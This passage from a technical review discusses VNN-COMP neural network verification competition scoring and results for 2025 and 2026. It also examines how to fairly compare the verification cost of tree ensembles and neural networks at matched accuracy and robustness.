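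The competing teams vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2025, there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers score the two tracks separately. Voting may favour benchmarks that many tools already support.

Proposers also set the time limits, which may add up to at most six hours per benchmark. More instances therefore mean less time for each:

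| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |

The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu comes from dividing six hours by 186 instances, not from how long an aircraft developer would wait for a proof.

Teams choose one of three similarly priced types of cloud machine: one with 64 processor cores and no GPU, one with 32 cores and a mid-range GPU, or one with 8 cores and an older GPU. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust its time limits to account for it. In 2025, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV.

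### How the points add up

A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" count as zero. A guess therefore pays off on average only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right, since

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0 \quad\text{means}\quad p > \tfrac{150}{160} = 0.9375 .$$

The organisers then divide the points by the best tool's points on the same benchmark and multiply by 100. On safeNLP in 2025, a tool called SobolBox had 1,010 correct answers and 21 wrong ones. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 1,080 instances and got 10,800 points. SobolBox's score was

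$$100 \times \frac{1{,}010 \times 10 - 21 \times 150}{10{,}800} = 100 \times \frac{6{,}950}{10{,}800} = 64.4 .$$

A tool's total is the sum of its benchmark scores. Every benchmark has the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a small benchmark. Cersyve, which tests safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances. Each is worth 8.3 points to a tool that solves them all, compared with 0.09 for an instance of safeNLP.

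The effect of an error also varies widely between benchmarks. In 2025, the tool CORA gave one wrong answer on each of these two benchmarks. On safeNLP, it lost 1.4 points as a result. On cersyve, it had 11 correct answers, but the penalty brought its total to −40. Negative totals count as zero, so CORA got no credit for those answers, and further errors have no effect once a tool's total on a benchmark is below zero.

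### The 2025 results

Kaulen and colleagues scored the seven tools of 2025 twice, because rounding can make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine but narrowly miss on another. The first scoring required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on it, and the second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The highest possible total in the regular track was 1,600.

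| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The order at the top is the same, but the exact check gave some tools credit for doubtful proofs. SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and reports "unsat" if none of those it finds breaks the property, although this is not a proof. It received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 647 of the 1,080 instances, which leaves only 433 that could be robust. The two tools therefore earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 instances. With the tolerance, SobolBox's wrong answers in the regular track rose from 55 to 437.

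A doubtful result can also lower other tools' scores, because scores are scaled to the best result. On CIFAR-100, NNV received credit for proving 190 of 200 instances and scored 100. α,β-CROWN solved 129 instances, 29 of them by finding counterexamples, and scored 67.9. At least 19 of NNV's proofs must conflict with those counterexamples. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's answers in the regular track counted as wrong. These answers may come from NNV's statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

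The shares of solved instances are more informative than the totals. The table gives them for benchmarks with very different network sizes, using the exact check:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN: solved | α,β-CROWN: unsolved | PyRAT: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 0% | 90.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| cora (image classification) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 82.2% |
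| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 43.0% |
| nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 0% | 20.6% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to these results. Both tools solved every cGAN instance, although the largest cGAN network has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 network. Only five inputs can vary in cGAN, and the properties restrict them to small ranges.

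Proposers can also make a benchmark harder through the instances they select. The CIFAR-100 proposers removed the examples that a simple bounding method could prove, so α,β-CROWN probably left a larger share unsolved (35.5%) than it would have on a random sample of test images.

### The Lisbon edition of July 2026

The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points in the regular track. The table shows the first five tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth:

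| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck was a new verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, yet it solved 92% of the regular instances. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then computes bounds, and never splits a problem into cases. It solved 46% of the regular instances, including 149 of 150 in a malware detection benchmark. A benchmark that a tool can solve almost entirely without splitting is of little use for comparing how well verifiers search.

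NeuralSAT solved 89.2% of safeNLP, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero. Without those penalties, its total would have been 1,814.7, which would have put it in third place, just ahead of PyRAT.

As in 2025, the share of instances solved depended heavily on how the proposers chose them. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some properties allow only a single pixel to change. It solved only 63.3% of the benchmark that uses the CNN-7 networks from the previous section. That benchmark's proposers had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties and then deliberately included many that took it a long time. Three in ten of the chosen instances had timed out after 1,000 seconds.

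The main rule change concerned counterexamples, whose inputs now have to satisfy the property's limits exactly. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and tools that reported a proof are penalised. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools are not penalised because of it. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers in borderline cases.

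The organisers kept the six-hour limit per benchmark in the rules, although the time limits for LinearizeNN totalled 15 hours and those for the power-grid benchmark totalled 11.5. They also published the evaluation software, so other groups can run the same procedure on their own servers.

### What the scores leave out

VNN-COMP dropped its speed bonus in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026, so a tool's rank depends only on how many instances it solves within the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and NNV took 98.3 seconds, and both earned 10 points. Readers can still compare speed because Ladner and colleagues publish times for individual instances.

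VNN-COMP also awards no points for a network's accuracy. The two vision transformers in one benchmark classify 59.78% and 62.21% of their test images correctly. A network that always predicts the same class would be perfectly robust and trivial to verify, but useless.

The scores are also weak evidence that a proof is correct when no other tool can contradict it. In 2026, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every instance on which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

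Because teams tune their tools for the benchmarks, a user with a new network may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on all benchmarks without tuning, but the ranking does not separate tuned from untuned tools.

### Tree ensembles have no counterpart

All 30 VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks contain neural networks, and none of the 13 tool descriptions mentions support for tree ensembles. VNN-COMP therefore does not provide the benchmark spanning different types of model that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found missing in 2019.

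The file formats are not the main obstacle. ONNX has operators for tree ensembles, and ONNX Runtime, which the organisers use to check counterexamples, can run them. The VNN-LIB lines for the toy network would also describe the robustness of the toy ensemble, because they mention only inputs and outputs. However, VNN-LIB is a standard for neural networks, so a tree track would have to define which tree operators it covers and what they mean.

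The verifiers are a bigger obstacle because they are designed for networks, whereas a decision tree consists almost entirely of switches between branches. In the original database application behind the nn4sys benchmark, a first network selects which of several second-stage networks handles an input. The benchmark's proposers found this "switch" inconvenient or unsupported in verification tools, so they trained one larger network instead.

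A tree can be rewritten as a network with step functions, which jump from one value to another at a threshold. But using such networks as benchmarks would test verifiers on functions that few of them handle well. The 2026 traffic-sign networks contain similar jumps, and only three tools solved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and none of them proved a property. The small number of tools that solved anything is stronger evidence of this difficulty than the lack of proofs, which is weak evidence alone because at most nine instances could have been provable.

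A platform such as CAISAR, which passes properties to several verifiers, could in principle connect to a tree verifier too. That would give users a common interface, but researchers would still lack common models, instances and time limits.

Tree verification papers share datasets, and many use MNIST, but each group trains its own ensembles and sets its own time limits, which range from 10 seconds for one bound to 12 hours for a search over ε. The published times are therefore not comparable, and ranking the verifiers would require rerunning them on the same instances.

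### What a tree track would need

A tree track could adopt much of VNN-COMP's procedure, including the machines, the random seeds and the penalty for wrong answers, but other parts would need new rules. Six hours would be enough to run 720 instances at 30 seconds each.

Tree libraries differ in whether an input equal to a threshold goes left or right, and in how they round numbers. In a ReLU network, a small rounding error in the input normally changes the output only slightly, so a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output makes sense. In tree A, however, moving x₁ from 0.3 to 0.3000001 changes the output from −3 to 1. A tree track would have to specify the number format and how to handle ties, and check which leaf each input reaches.

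The benchmarks should vary the number of trees, their depth and the number of features separately. They should include both random forests and boosted trees, as well as models with ordinary and robust training.

**Separate benchmarks for easy-to-verify ensembles.** VNN-COMP already has a benchmark of "two-level lattice" networks, for which specialised algorithms are fast. Its proposer wanted to compare those algorithms with general tools. A tree benchmark could make the same comparison for the ensembles that Calzavara and colleagues train to be easy to verify, as long as their results are kept separate from those for ordinary ensembles.

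For models with several classes, the property has to specify whether an attack succeeds when any other class wins or only when a particular one does. Otherwise, tools that check classes in pairs could answer a different question from other tools.

Many small ensembles take milliseconds to verify. If most tools solve every instance, a score without a speed bonus would rank those tools equally. The track should report curves of instances solved over time and include ensembles large enough to cause timeouts.

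If the organisers ran one instance at a time on a 64-core machine, a single-core tool would leave 63 cores idle. Kaulen and colleagues list a mode that processes instances in batches among their ideas for future competitions. Such a mode would matter even more for tree verifiers.

The track would also need enough entrants. Veritas, VoTE, SILVA, the merging method and the integer program would make a reasonable start, and the organisers could run any of them as a baseline if its developers did not enter.

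### Fixing the model or fixing the task

Even a well-designed tree track would rank tree verifiers only against each other. A score of 100 means only that a tool did best on that benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on both ACAS Xu, where it solved every instance, and the CNN-7 benchmark, where it solved 63.3%. The best tree tool and the best network tool could both score 100 even if one took a hundredth of a second per instance and the other took a minute.

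Comparing the share of instances solved or raw times between the two tracks would not help either. Proposers choose instances to challenge the tools in their own track, so the results would partly reflect how hard they made each track. The models in the two tracks would also perform different tasks, possibly with very different accuracy.

VNN-COMP fixes the model because it asks which tool verifies that model best. Someone who has to choose between a tree ensemble and a network has not fixed the model yet. The task has to stay the same instead:

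| | VNN-COMP or a tree track | Comparison of trees and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Model, property, time limit | Dataset, test examples, ε, required accuracy, time limit |
| Free to vary | Verifier | Model and verifier |
| Question | Which tool is best on this model? | Which kind of model is cheaper to verify for this task? |

The cora benchmark partly follows the second design. Its nine networks share one architecture, trained with three methods on each of three image datasets, and two of the methods aim to make verification easier. But the score adds up the instances from all nine networks, so it ranks the verifiers and does not show which training method gives the best combination of accuracy and verification time.

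In a competition with a fixed task, entrants would submit a model together with a verifier. To speed up proofs, they could use fewer trees, a narrower network or robust training, as long as the model stayed accurate enough. VNN-COMP rules out such changes because they would make the comparison of tools unfair, but a comparison for someone choosing a model has to measure their effects.

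## Matching accuracy before comparing times

A comparison that fixes the task still leaves the researcher to decide how large each model should be. That decision can determine the result, because a smaller model is usually both faster to verify and less accurate. Suppose a researcher trains three tree ensembles and three networks on the same dataset and measures the average verification time per test example. All the numbers here are invented:

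| Size | Trees: accuracy | Trees: time | Network: accuracy | Network: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 0.1 s | 93% | 10 s |
| Medium | 93% | 2 s | 95% | 40 s |
| Large | 95% | 60 s | 96% | 200 s |

The speed comparison between trees and networks changes greatly depending on how the six models are matched. Verification is 400 times faster for the small tree ensemble than for the medium network, but the network is five percentage points more accurate. When both reach 93% accuracy, verification is five times faster for trees, whereas at 95% it is 1.5 times faster for the network.

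A plot of time against accuracy, with time on a logarithmic scale, shows why the ratio changes. Between 93% and 95%, verification time rises 30-fold for the trees and only fourfold for the networks. If straight lines connect the points, the two curves cross at the accuracy a (in percent) for which

$$2 \times 30^{(a-93)/2} = 10 \times 4^{(a-93)/2},$$

which is about 94.6%, at a time of about 30 seconds.

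The curves overlap only between 93% and 95% accuracy. They include no network below 93%, where a smaller one might take much less than 10 seconds. They also include no tree ensemble above 95%, so a user who needs 96% has to choose the network unless a larger ensemble reaches that accuracy.

### The procedure

1. Fix the training, validation and test examples, the property, ε and the time limit.
2. Train models of many sizes of each kind, with equal tuning effort.
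3. On the validation examples, discard every model that another model of the same kind matches or beats on both accuracy and verification time.
4. Measure the accuracy of the remaining models on the whole test set, and their verification times on one random sample of it.
5. Plot time against accuracy and compare the two curves where they overlap. If the accuracy that matters falls between two points, train another model there.
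6. Repeat everything with new splits and random seeds.

Equal tuning effort can mean trying the same number of settings or using the same amount of computing. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns). For most kinds, it tried one default setting and 200 random ones, with up to an hour for each setting on each training split. It scored the settings by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing and trains on the rest. With a single validation set instead, every model scored worse and the ranking favoured those that already average several models.

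A verification study also has to tune for verification speed, or it will find the most accurate models rather than the ones that are fastest to verify at a given accuracy. Verifying every candidate on every example would take a lot of compute. Gerlach and colleagues had a similar problem when they tuned tree ensembles for robustness, so they verified the candidates only on the validation set, a small part of the data. The same runs could supply the times for step 3.

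### A measured curve for trees

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured the tree half of such a plot on the vehicle collision data. The table shows their boosted models, with the total time for 3,000 test examples at ε = 0.05 and the share of examples on which the model was robust:

| Trees and maximum depth | Accuracy | Time | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 1 s | 44.5% |
| 25 trees, depth 5 | 93.8% | 2 s | 40.4% |
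| 20 trees, depth 10 | 95.5% | 26 s | 34.4% |
| 25 trees, depth 10 | 95.7% | 69 s | 34.0% |
| 20 trees, depth 15 | 95.8% | 222 s | 34.0% |
| 25 trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 511 s | 33.8% |

Raising accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0% increased verification time about 500-fold, so readers could infer little about tree ensembles in general from the time for a single one.

The choice among models of equal accuracy also affects the comparison. A random forest with 93.0% accuracy took 273 seconds on the same data, and using it to represent trees would have made them look far slower than they do in the first row. Verification time can differ greatly even between two boosted models. On MNIST, with changes limited to windows of 5 × 5 pixels, 300 trees of depth 5 and 50 trees of depth 10 both reached 95.7% accuracy, but the larger ensemble took 1,551 seconds to verify and the smaller one took 159. Step 3 of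 the procedure removes such slow models so that they don't distort the comparison.

The plot has no results for neural networks. Ehlers had earlier verified a neural network trained on the same collision problem, but with a tenth as many examples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated more examples because the amount of training data limits how large a tree ensemble can grow. Adding Ehlers's network to their results would therefore mix the effect of the model with the effect of the amount of training data.

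### How close the accuracies have to be

An accuracy of 96% on 3,000 test examples has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The last four models in the table differ in accuracy by at most half a point, or 15 examples, although their verification times differ by a factor of 20. On this evidence, 96.0% cannot be considered a real improvement over 95.5%.

Testing both models on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share d of n test examples and the two accuracies are nearly equal, the margin of error for the difference is about

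$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With d = 6%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy takes roughly 9,200 examples. Measuring accuracy takes little compute, so a study can use every available test example for it, even if it can verify only a few hundred.

Small errors in accuracy matter because the curves are steep. In the invented example, suppose the large tree ensemble's true accuracy is 95.5% instead of 95%. Interpolation then gives about 30 seconds for trees at 95% accuracy, which is faster than the network's 40 seconds. A reported 1.5-fold advantage is therefore too small to trust without repeated runs.

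Gerlach and colleagues repeated their training experiment seven times with the same test examples, so their results reflect the randomness of training but not of the choice of test examples. Erickson and colleagues used 30 different splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and 9 for larger ones, and resampled the results to get 95% intervals. A verification study could calculate the time ratio at the chosen accuracy in each repeat and report the median with an interval. If the interval includes 1, the study has not shown that either kind is faster.

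### Equal accuracy with unequal robustness

Two models with the same accuracy can present a verifier with very different problems. In Gerlach and colleagues' results on the fraud data, an ordinary random forest and a forest trained with Groot, which chooses each split with an attacker in mind, both had a median accuracy of 0.77. At the same ε, the verified robust accuracy was 0.10 for the ordinary forest and 0.76 for the Groot forest, so the verifier found counterexamples for most of the examples that the ordinary forest classified correctly, but for very few of those that the Groot forest classified correctly.

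This matters for timing because counterexamples are often cheaper to find than proofs. Suppose two models each classify 930 of 1,000 examples correctly, and for both models a proof takes 5 seconds and a counterexample 0.1 seconds. The first model is robust on 900 examples and the second on 400. The average times are

$$\frac{900 \times 5 + 30 \times 0.1}{930} \approx 4.8 \text{ s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{400 \times 5 + 530 \times 0.1}{930} \approx 2.2 \text{ s}.$$

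The less robust model looks more than twice as fast to verify, although its proofs take just as long.

The fairest comparison therefore sets a target, such as at least 93% accuracy and at least 80% verified robust accuracy at the chosen ε, and finds the fastest model of each kind that meets it. Undecided examples count as failures, so a model can miss the target because it lacks robustness or because its verifier is slow. Rerunning the undecided examples with a longer time limit helps show which.

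A high robustness score can also come from a model that almost always predicts the most common class. If 77% of the examples belong to that class, the model's accuracy is still about 77%. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models on the fraud data became more like this. Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem.

### Robust training on both sides or neither

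Robust training can change verification time so much that applying it to only one kind of model would spoil the comparison. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods for trees, some ordinary and some robust, and on each dataset the verification times of the resulting models differed about a hundredfold.

Training choices can make verification slower or faster. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's experiments, training on noisy data made forests more robust but slower to verify. For 20 trees with maximum depth 15, the robust share rose from 34.1% to 42.4%, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and verification time rose about tenfold. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, trained networks specifically to make verification faster. A network could therefore be faster to verify than a forest mainly because the network was trained robustly or the forest was trained on noisy data, rather than because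 of the model type.

A study can avoid this by running two comparisons, one with ordinary training for both models and one with robust training for both. Robust methods usually have their own training radius, which needs as much tuning as the other settings. Gerlach and colleagues tuned it separately from the ε used for verification.

### The same ε after preprocessing

Tree ensembles usually work on the original features, while networks need rescaled ones. If a study applies the same ε to the rescaled features for the network and to the original features for the trees, the verifiers check different properties.

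Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 2, and each may change by 0.5 in its original units. After the network's preprocessing divides by the standard deviation, the allowed changes are 0.05 and 0.25, so the network verifier needs a box with a different radius for each feature. If the preprocessing also mixes features through weighted sums, the box becomes a slanted region. The simplest solution is then to add the preprocessing to the network as its first layer and state the property in the original units.

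Categories need more care because a network often represents three colours as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a small change to these numbers gives an input that represents no colour. Gerlach and colleagues replaced each category with a whole number, which arbitrarily puts some categories closer together than others. A study could hold categories fixed and let only the numerical features change, or list the allowed replacements for both models.

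### Where accuracies overlap on tabular data

Recent benchmarks suggest that well-tuned trees and networks reach similar accuracy on many tabular datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that CatBoost (boosted trees) ranked first when each method used its best single setting. When they averaged models trained with different settings, the top three were TabM (a network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (a network). They conclude that with tuning and averaging, the best networks match or beat boosted trees.

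These rankings do not show that two models are equally accurate on any particular dataset. They come from Elo scores, which summarise how often one model beats another. The models are compared on how well they rank examples when there are two classes, and on the quality of their predicted probabilities when there are more. A verifier checks the predicted class, so a matched comparison has to use accuracy itself, measured after fixing the cutoff that turns scores into classes.

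TabM and RealMLP are multilayer perceptrons, networks made mostly of fully connected layers, and a user trains them separately for each dataset. Developers of tabular foundation models instead train a network once on a large collection of tables. The network then takes a new training set as part of its input and predicts without further training.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a successor to TabArena by some of the same researchers, tested three foundation models and eight other methods on 142 datasets. Foundation models did significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets and at least tied for best on another 20%. Tuned trees and multilayer perceptrons did better on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, and on grouped data, where a model has to predict for hospitals, customers or other units that were not in the training set.

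Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) makes stronger claims for the company's foundation model, including that it beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets with up to a million rows. *Beyond IID* added TabPFN-3 to its analysis of 22 large datasets and found it far behind. This result deserves some weight because several *Beyond IID* authors work for Prior Labs and had no obvious reason to make its model look worse.

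Two more comparisons favour foundation models on smaller datasets. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that they win about 83% of the time on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks scored by accuracy. A win can be very narrow, though. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the average score over 49 classification datasets was 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, a gap of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047).

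### Whether verifiers accept the leading tabular networks

Current verifiers suit multilayer perceptrons well. They may also be able to handle perceptrons with activation functions other than ReLU, since *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) extended α,β-CROWN to sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU, and to the multiplications in vision transformers.

However, the benchmark scores rarely come from a single network. By default, Erickson and colleagues average eight networks for each hyperparameter setting, one from each round of cross-validation. If each network has 512 hidden neurons, the verifier must handle 4,096 in total. Averaging the networks from the ten best settings would raise this to 80 networks and about 41,000 neurons.

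The same applies to trees. Eight boosted models of 200 trees each amount to 1,600 trees, more than in any exact robustness check described earlier. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead of raw scores, its output is no longer a sum of leaf values, and most tree verifiers would need changes to accept it.

A verification study should therefore train one network or one tree ensemble per setting and measure its accuracy, which will often be lower than the benchmark figure. Averaging over settings helped some models more than others. Without averaging, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP would all have scored lower than CatBoost did with averaging.

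Foundation models are much harder to verify. The TabPFN-3 classifier has 53 million parameters and predicts by comparing the new row with every training row. It gives each training row a score, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the training labels with those weights. Once the training data is fixed, a verifier can treat the training rows as constants, so local robustness is still well defined.

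However, the bounds are likely to be loose. With 10,000 training rows, if the verifier bounds each score only to within ±0.5 and treats the scores as independent, the weight of any one row can vary by a factor of about seven. Similar uncertainty builds up in the earlier attention layers. The model also averages several copies of itself that use different preprocessing.

auto_LiRPA, the software library behind α,β-CROWN, can derive bounds for general computations, so the model's structure need not rule out an attempt. But Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, are still developing new ways to bound the attention step in transformers, the family to which TabPFN belongs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 vision-transformer instances in VNN-COMP. On a model like TabPFN-3, current tools would probably leave most robust examples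 undecided.

Many examples might not be robust. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL were vulnerable to attacks despite competitive accuracy. An attack can quickly show that such examples are not robust without computing any bounds, which is another reason to compare models at equal verified robust accuracy.

For now, researchers running a matched comparison on tabular data have to use multilayer perceptrons and should disclose that they left out foundation models. On small datasets, the most accurate network available may be a foundation model. Large and grouped datasets suit the comparison better because tuned trees and multilayer perceptrons are both among the strongest methods there.

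### Images

The overlap is much narrower on images. On MNIST, the most accurate random forest that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verified reached 96.4%, and the most accurate boosted ensemble reached 96.3%. Larger ensembles can do somewhat better, but convolutional networks have exceeded 99% since the 1990s. To match the trees at 96%, a researcher would have to train a deliberately small network. The resulting time ratio would be valid at that accuracy, but of little use to someone who could use a 99% accurate network instead.

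Published accuracies cannot supply the missing half of the plot here either. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani shuffled the images and made their own test set, so their accuracies were measured on a different set of images from those reported for the standard MNIST test set.

The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where the two CNN-7 networks in VNN-COMP 2026 reached 83.5% and 85.4% accuracy. Tree ensembles trained on raw pixels usually score far lower. Each split in a tree tests one pixel, so moving an object a few pixels can change the results of most splits. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it handles such shifts much better. Erickson and colleagues left image datasets out of TabArena because it is unclear whether tabular methods are a reasonable alternative for them.

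Simplifying the task can increase the overlap in accuracy between tree ensembles and neural networks. Chen and colleagues, for example, verified trees that only had to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6. A network compared with those trees would have to be trained on the same two digits, and the result would not carry over to recognising all ten.

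## What published comparisons of trees and networks found

Several of the researchers who describe trees as easier to verify than networks study policies, which are models that control a system by picking the next action based on its current state. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees as policies partly because their structure makes them easy to verify. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller wrote that tree ensembles represent policies about as well as neural networks do but are easier to verify.

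Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani accepted the argument from structure but warned that large ensembles can still be hard to verify because they have so many path combinations. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues emphasized this difficulty much more in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). They noted that complete tree verifiers do not always finish within reasonable time and memory, and that when they don't, an ensemble's robustness can only be estimated. In their 2024 paper on boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues called exact methods "doomed to fail" on large ensembles.

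These positions are compatible. Calzavara and colleagues write about how hard trees are to verify in absolute terms, while the other claim is that trees are easier to verify than networks. A large ensemble could be too hard for every exact tool, and an equally accurate network could be harder still. Evidence that trees are easier has to include measurements of both trees and networks.

### A single tree from a Pong player

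Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to copy a neural network that already performs the task:

1. Let the network act, and record each state and the network's choice.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree act, ask the network what it would have done in the states the tree reached, add the answers to the records and train again.

VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action does serious harm, so the tree does not have to copy choices that hardly matter. Its trees were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier imitation method.

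Bastani and colleagues verified correct play in a toy version of Pong and checked stability and robustness. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, a general logic solver proved the extracted tree's properties within seconds. Bastani and colleagues say that verifying their trees scales orders of magnitude better than the methods available for neural policies.

The result is good evidence for single trees, but it does not extend to ensembles, for which verification is NP-complete. The experiment also dates from 2018, before the current generation of network verifiers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani expected single trees to be too weak for many realistic problems, so they built a verifier for ensembles.

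A proof about the extracted tree does not cover the network it came from. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures how closely the network's behavior matches what was proved about the tree. The verified tree had a collision probability of 0.3%, and the original network collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes. Across the safety properties, the tree and the network differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

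The guaranteed limit on this difference is much looser. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share δ of states, and an episode has H steps, then

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\delta .$$

The reported agreement for trees of depth 15 was 97.9%, so δ = 0.021. For an episode of 10 steps and a verified collision probability of 0.3%, the formula guarantees only a collision rate of at most 21.3% for the network. From 48 steps onwards the limit exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The evidence for the network's low collision rate therefore comes from simulation. The study doesn't report a verification time for the network to compare with the tree's.

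### Tree ensembles that imitate neural policies

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues ran a much closer comparison in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). They trained random forests and boosted trees to imitate neural policies, then verified both the ensembles and the original neural policies with the same overall method. The team had expertise in verifying both kinds of model, since it included developers of Veritas and of the earlier verification method for neural policies.

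The benchmarks were planning problems:

- **Blocksworld:** rearranging stacks of blocks.
- **Transport:** moving packages by truck, with a second version that also tells the policy how many packages are to the left of the truck.
- **Beluga:** storing aircraft parts on racks and sending them to a factory in the right order. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. The problem comes from Airbus's logistics.
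- **Turtlebot:** steering a small robot towards a target with distance sensors, without hitting obstacles.

A policy is unsafe if it can take the system from an allowed start state to an unsafe state before reaching the goal. Checking this differs from checking local robustness because the verifier has to follow the policy through many steps, and one action can have several outcomes.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural policies |
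|---|---|---|
| Source | Trained to imitate the neural policies | Taken from earlier work or trained for the study |
| Selection | Highest reward, with ties going to better goal-reaching, then to smaller models | Average reward within 1% of the best network |
| Safety filter | No unsafe run in simulation | No unsafe run in simulation |
| Solver for questions about the model | Veritas | Marabou |
| Overall method | Policy predicate abstraction | Policy predicate abstraction |
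| Limits | 12 hours and 4 GB, on CPUs | 12 hours and 4 GB, on CPUs |

The selection and safety rules in the table apply to the planning benchmarks other than Turtlebot. The quality match on those benchmarks is fairly strong. Jain and colleagues ran each tree policy from 10,000 random start states and measured its reward, how often it reached the goal and how often it agreed with its teacher. They tried ensembles of 5 to 30 trees with maximum depths between 4 and 15. For boosted trees they also tried three learning rates, for a total of 60 boosted settings per teacher.

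### How the shared method works

Policy predicate abstraction groups states and determines which groups the policy can move between. In an invented example, a robot on a line starts at position 3 or lower and crashes at position 8. Its policy moves one step forward at positions 0 to 4 and at position 7, and stays put everywhere else.

1. Form two groups, "below 8" and "8 or above". Ask whether the policy can ever move from the first to the second. It can, at position 7.
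2. Check whether the path is real. No start position leads to a crash in one step, so this path is a false alarm.
3. Split the first group into "5 or below" and "6 or 7". Ask whether the policy can move from the former to the latter. Only a step forward from 5 would do this, and the policy stays put there.

The robot can never leave the group "5 or below", so the policy is safe.

Each question is whether the model can choose a particular action anywhere in a given region, which is almost the same form as a robustness check. Verification time is roughly the number of questions multiplied by the time per question. Both can differ between a tree policy and its teacher, because even a close copy may need a different grouping of states.

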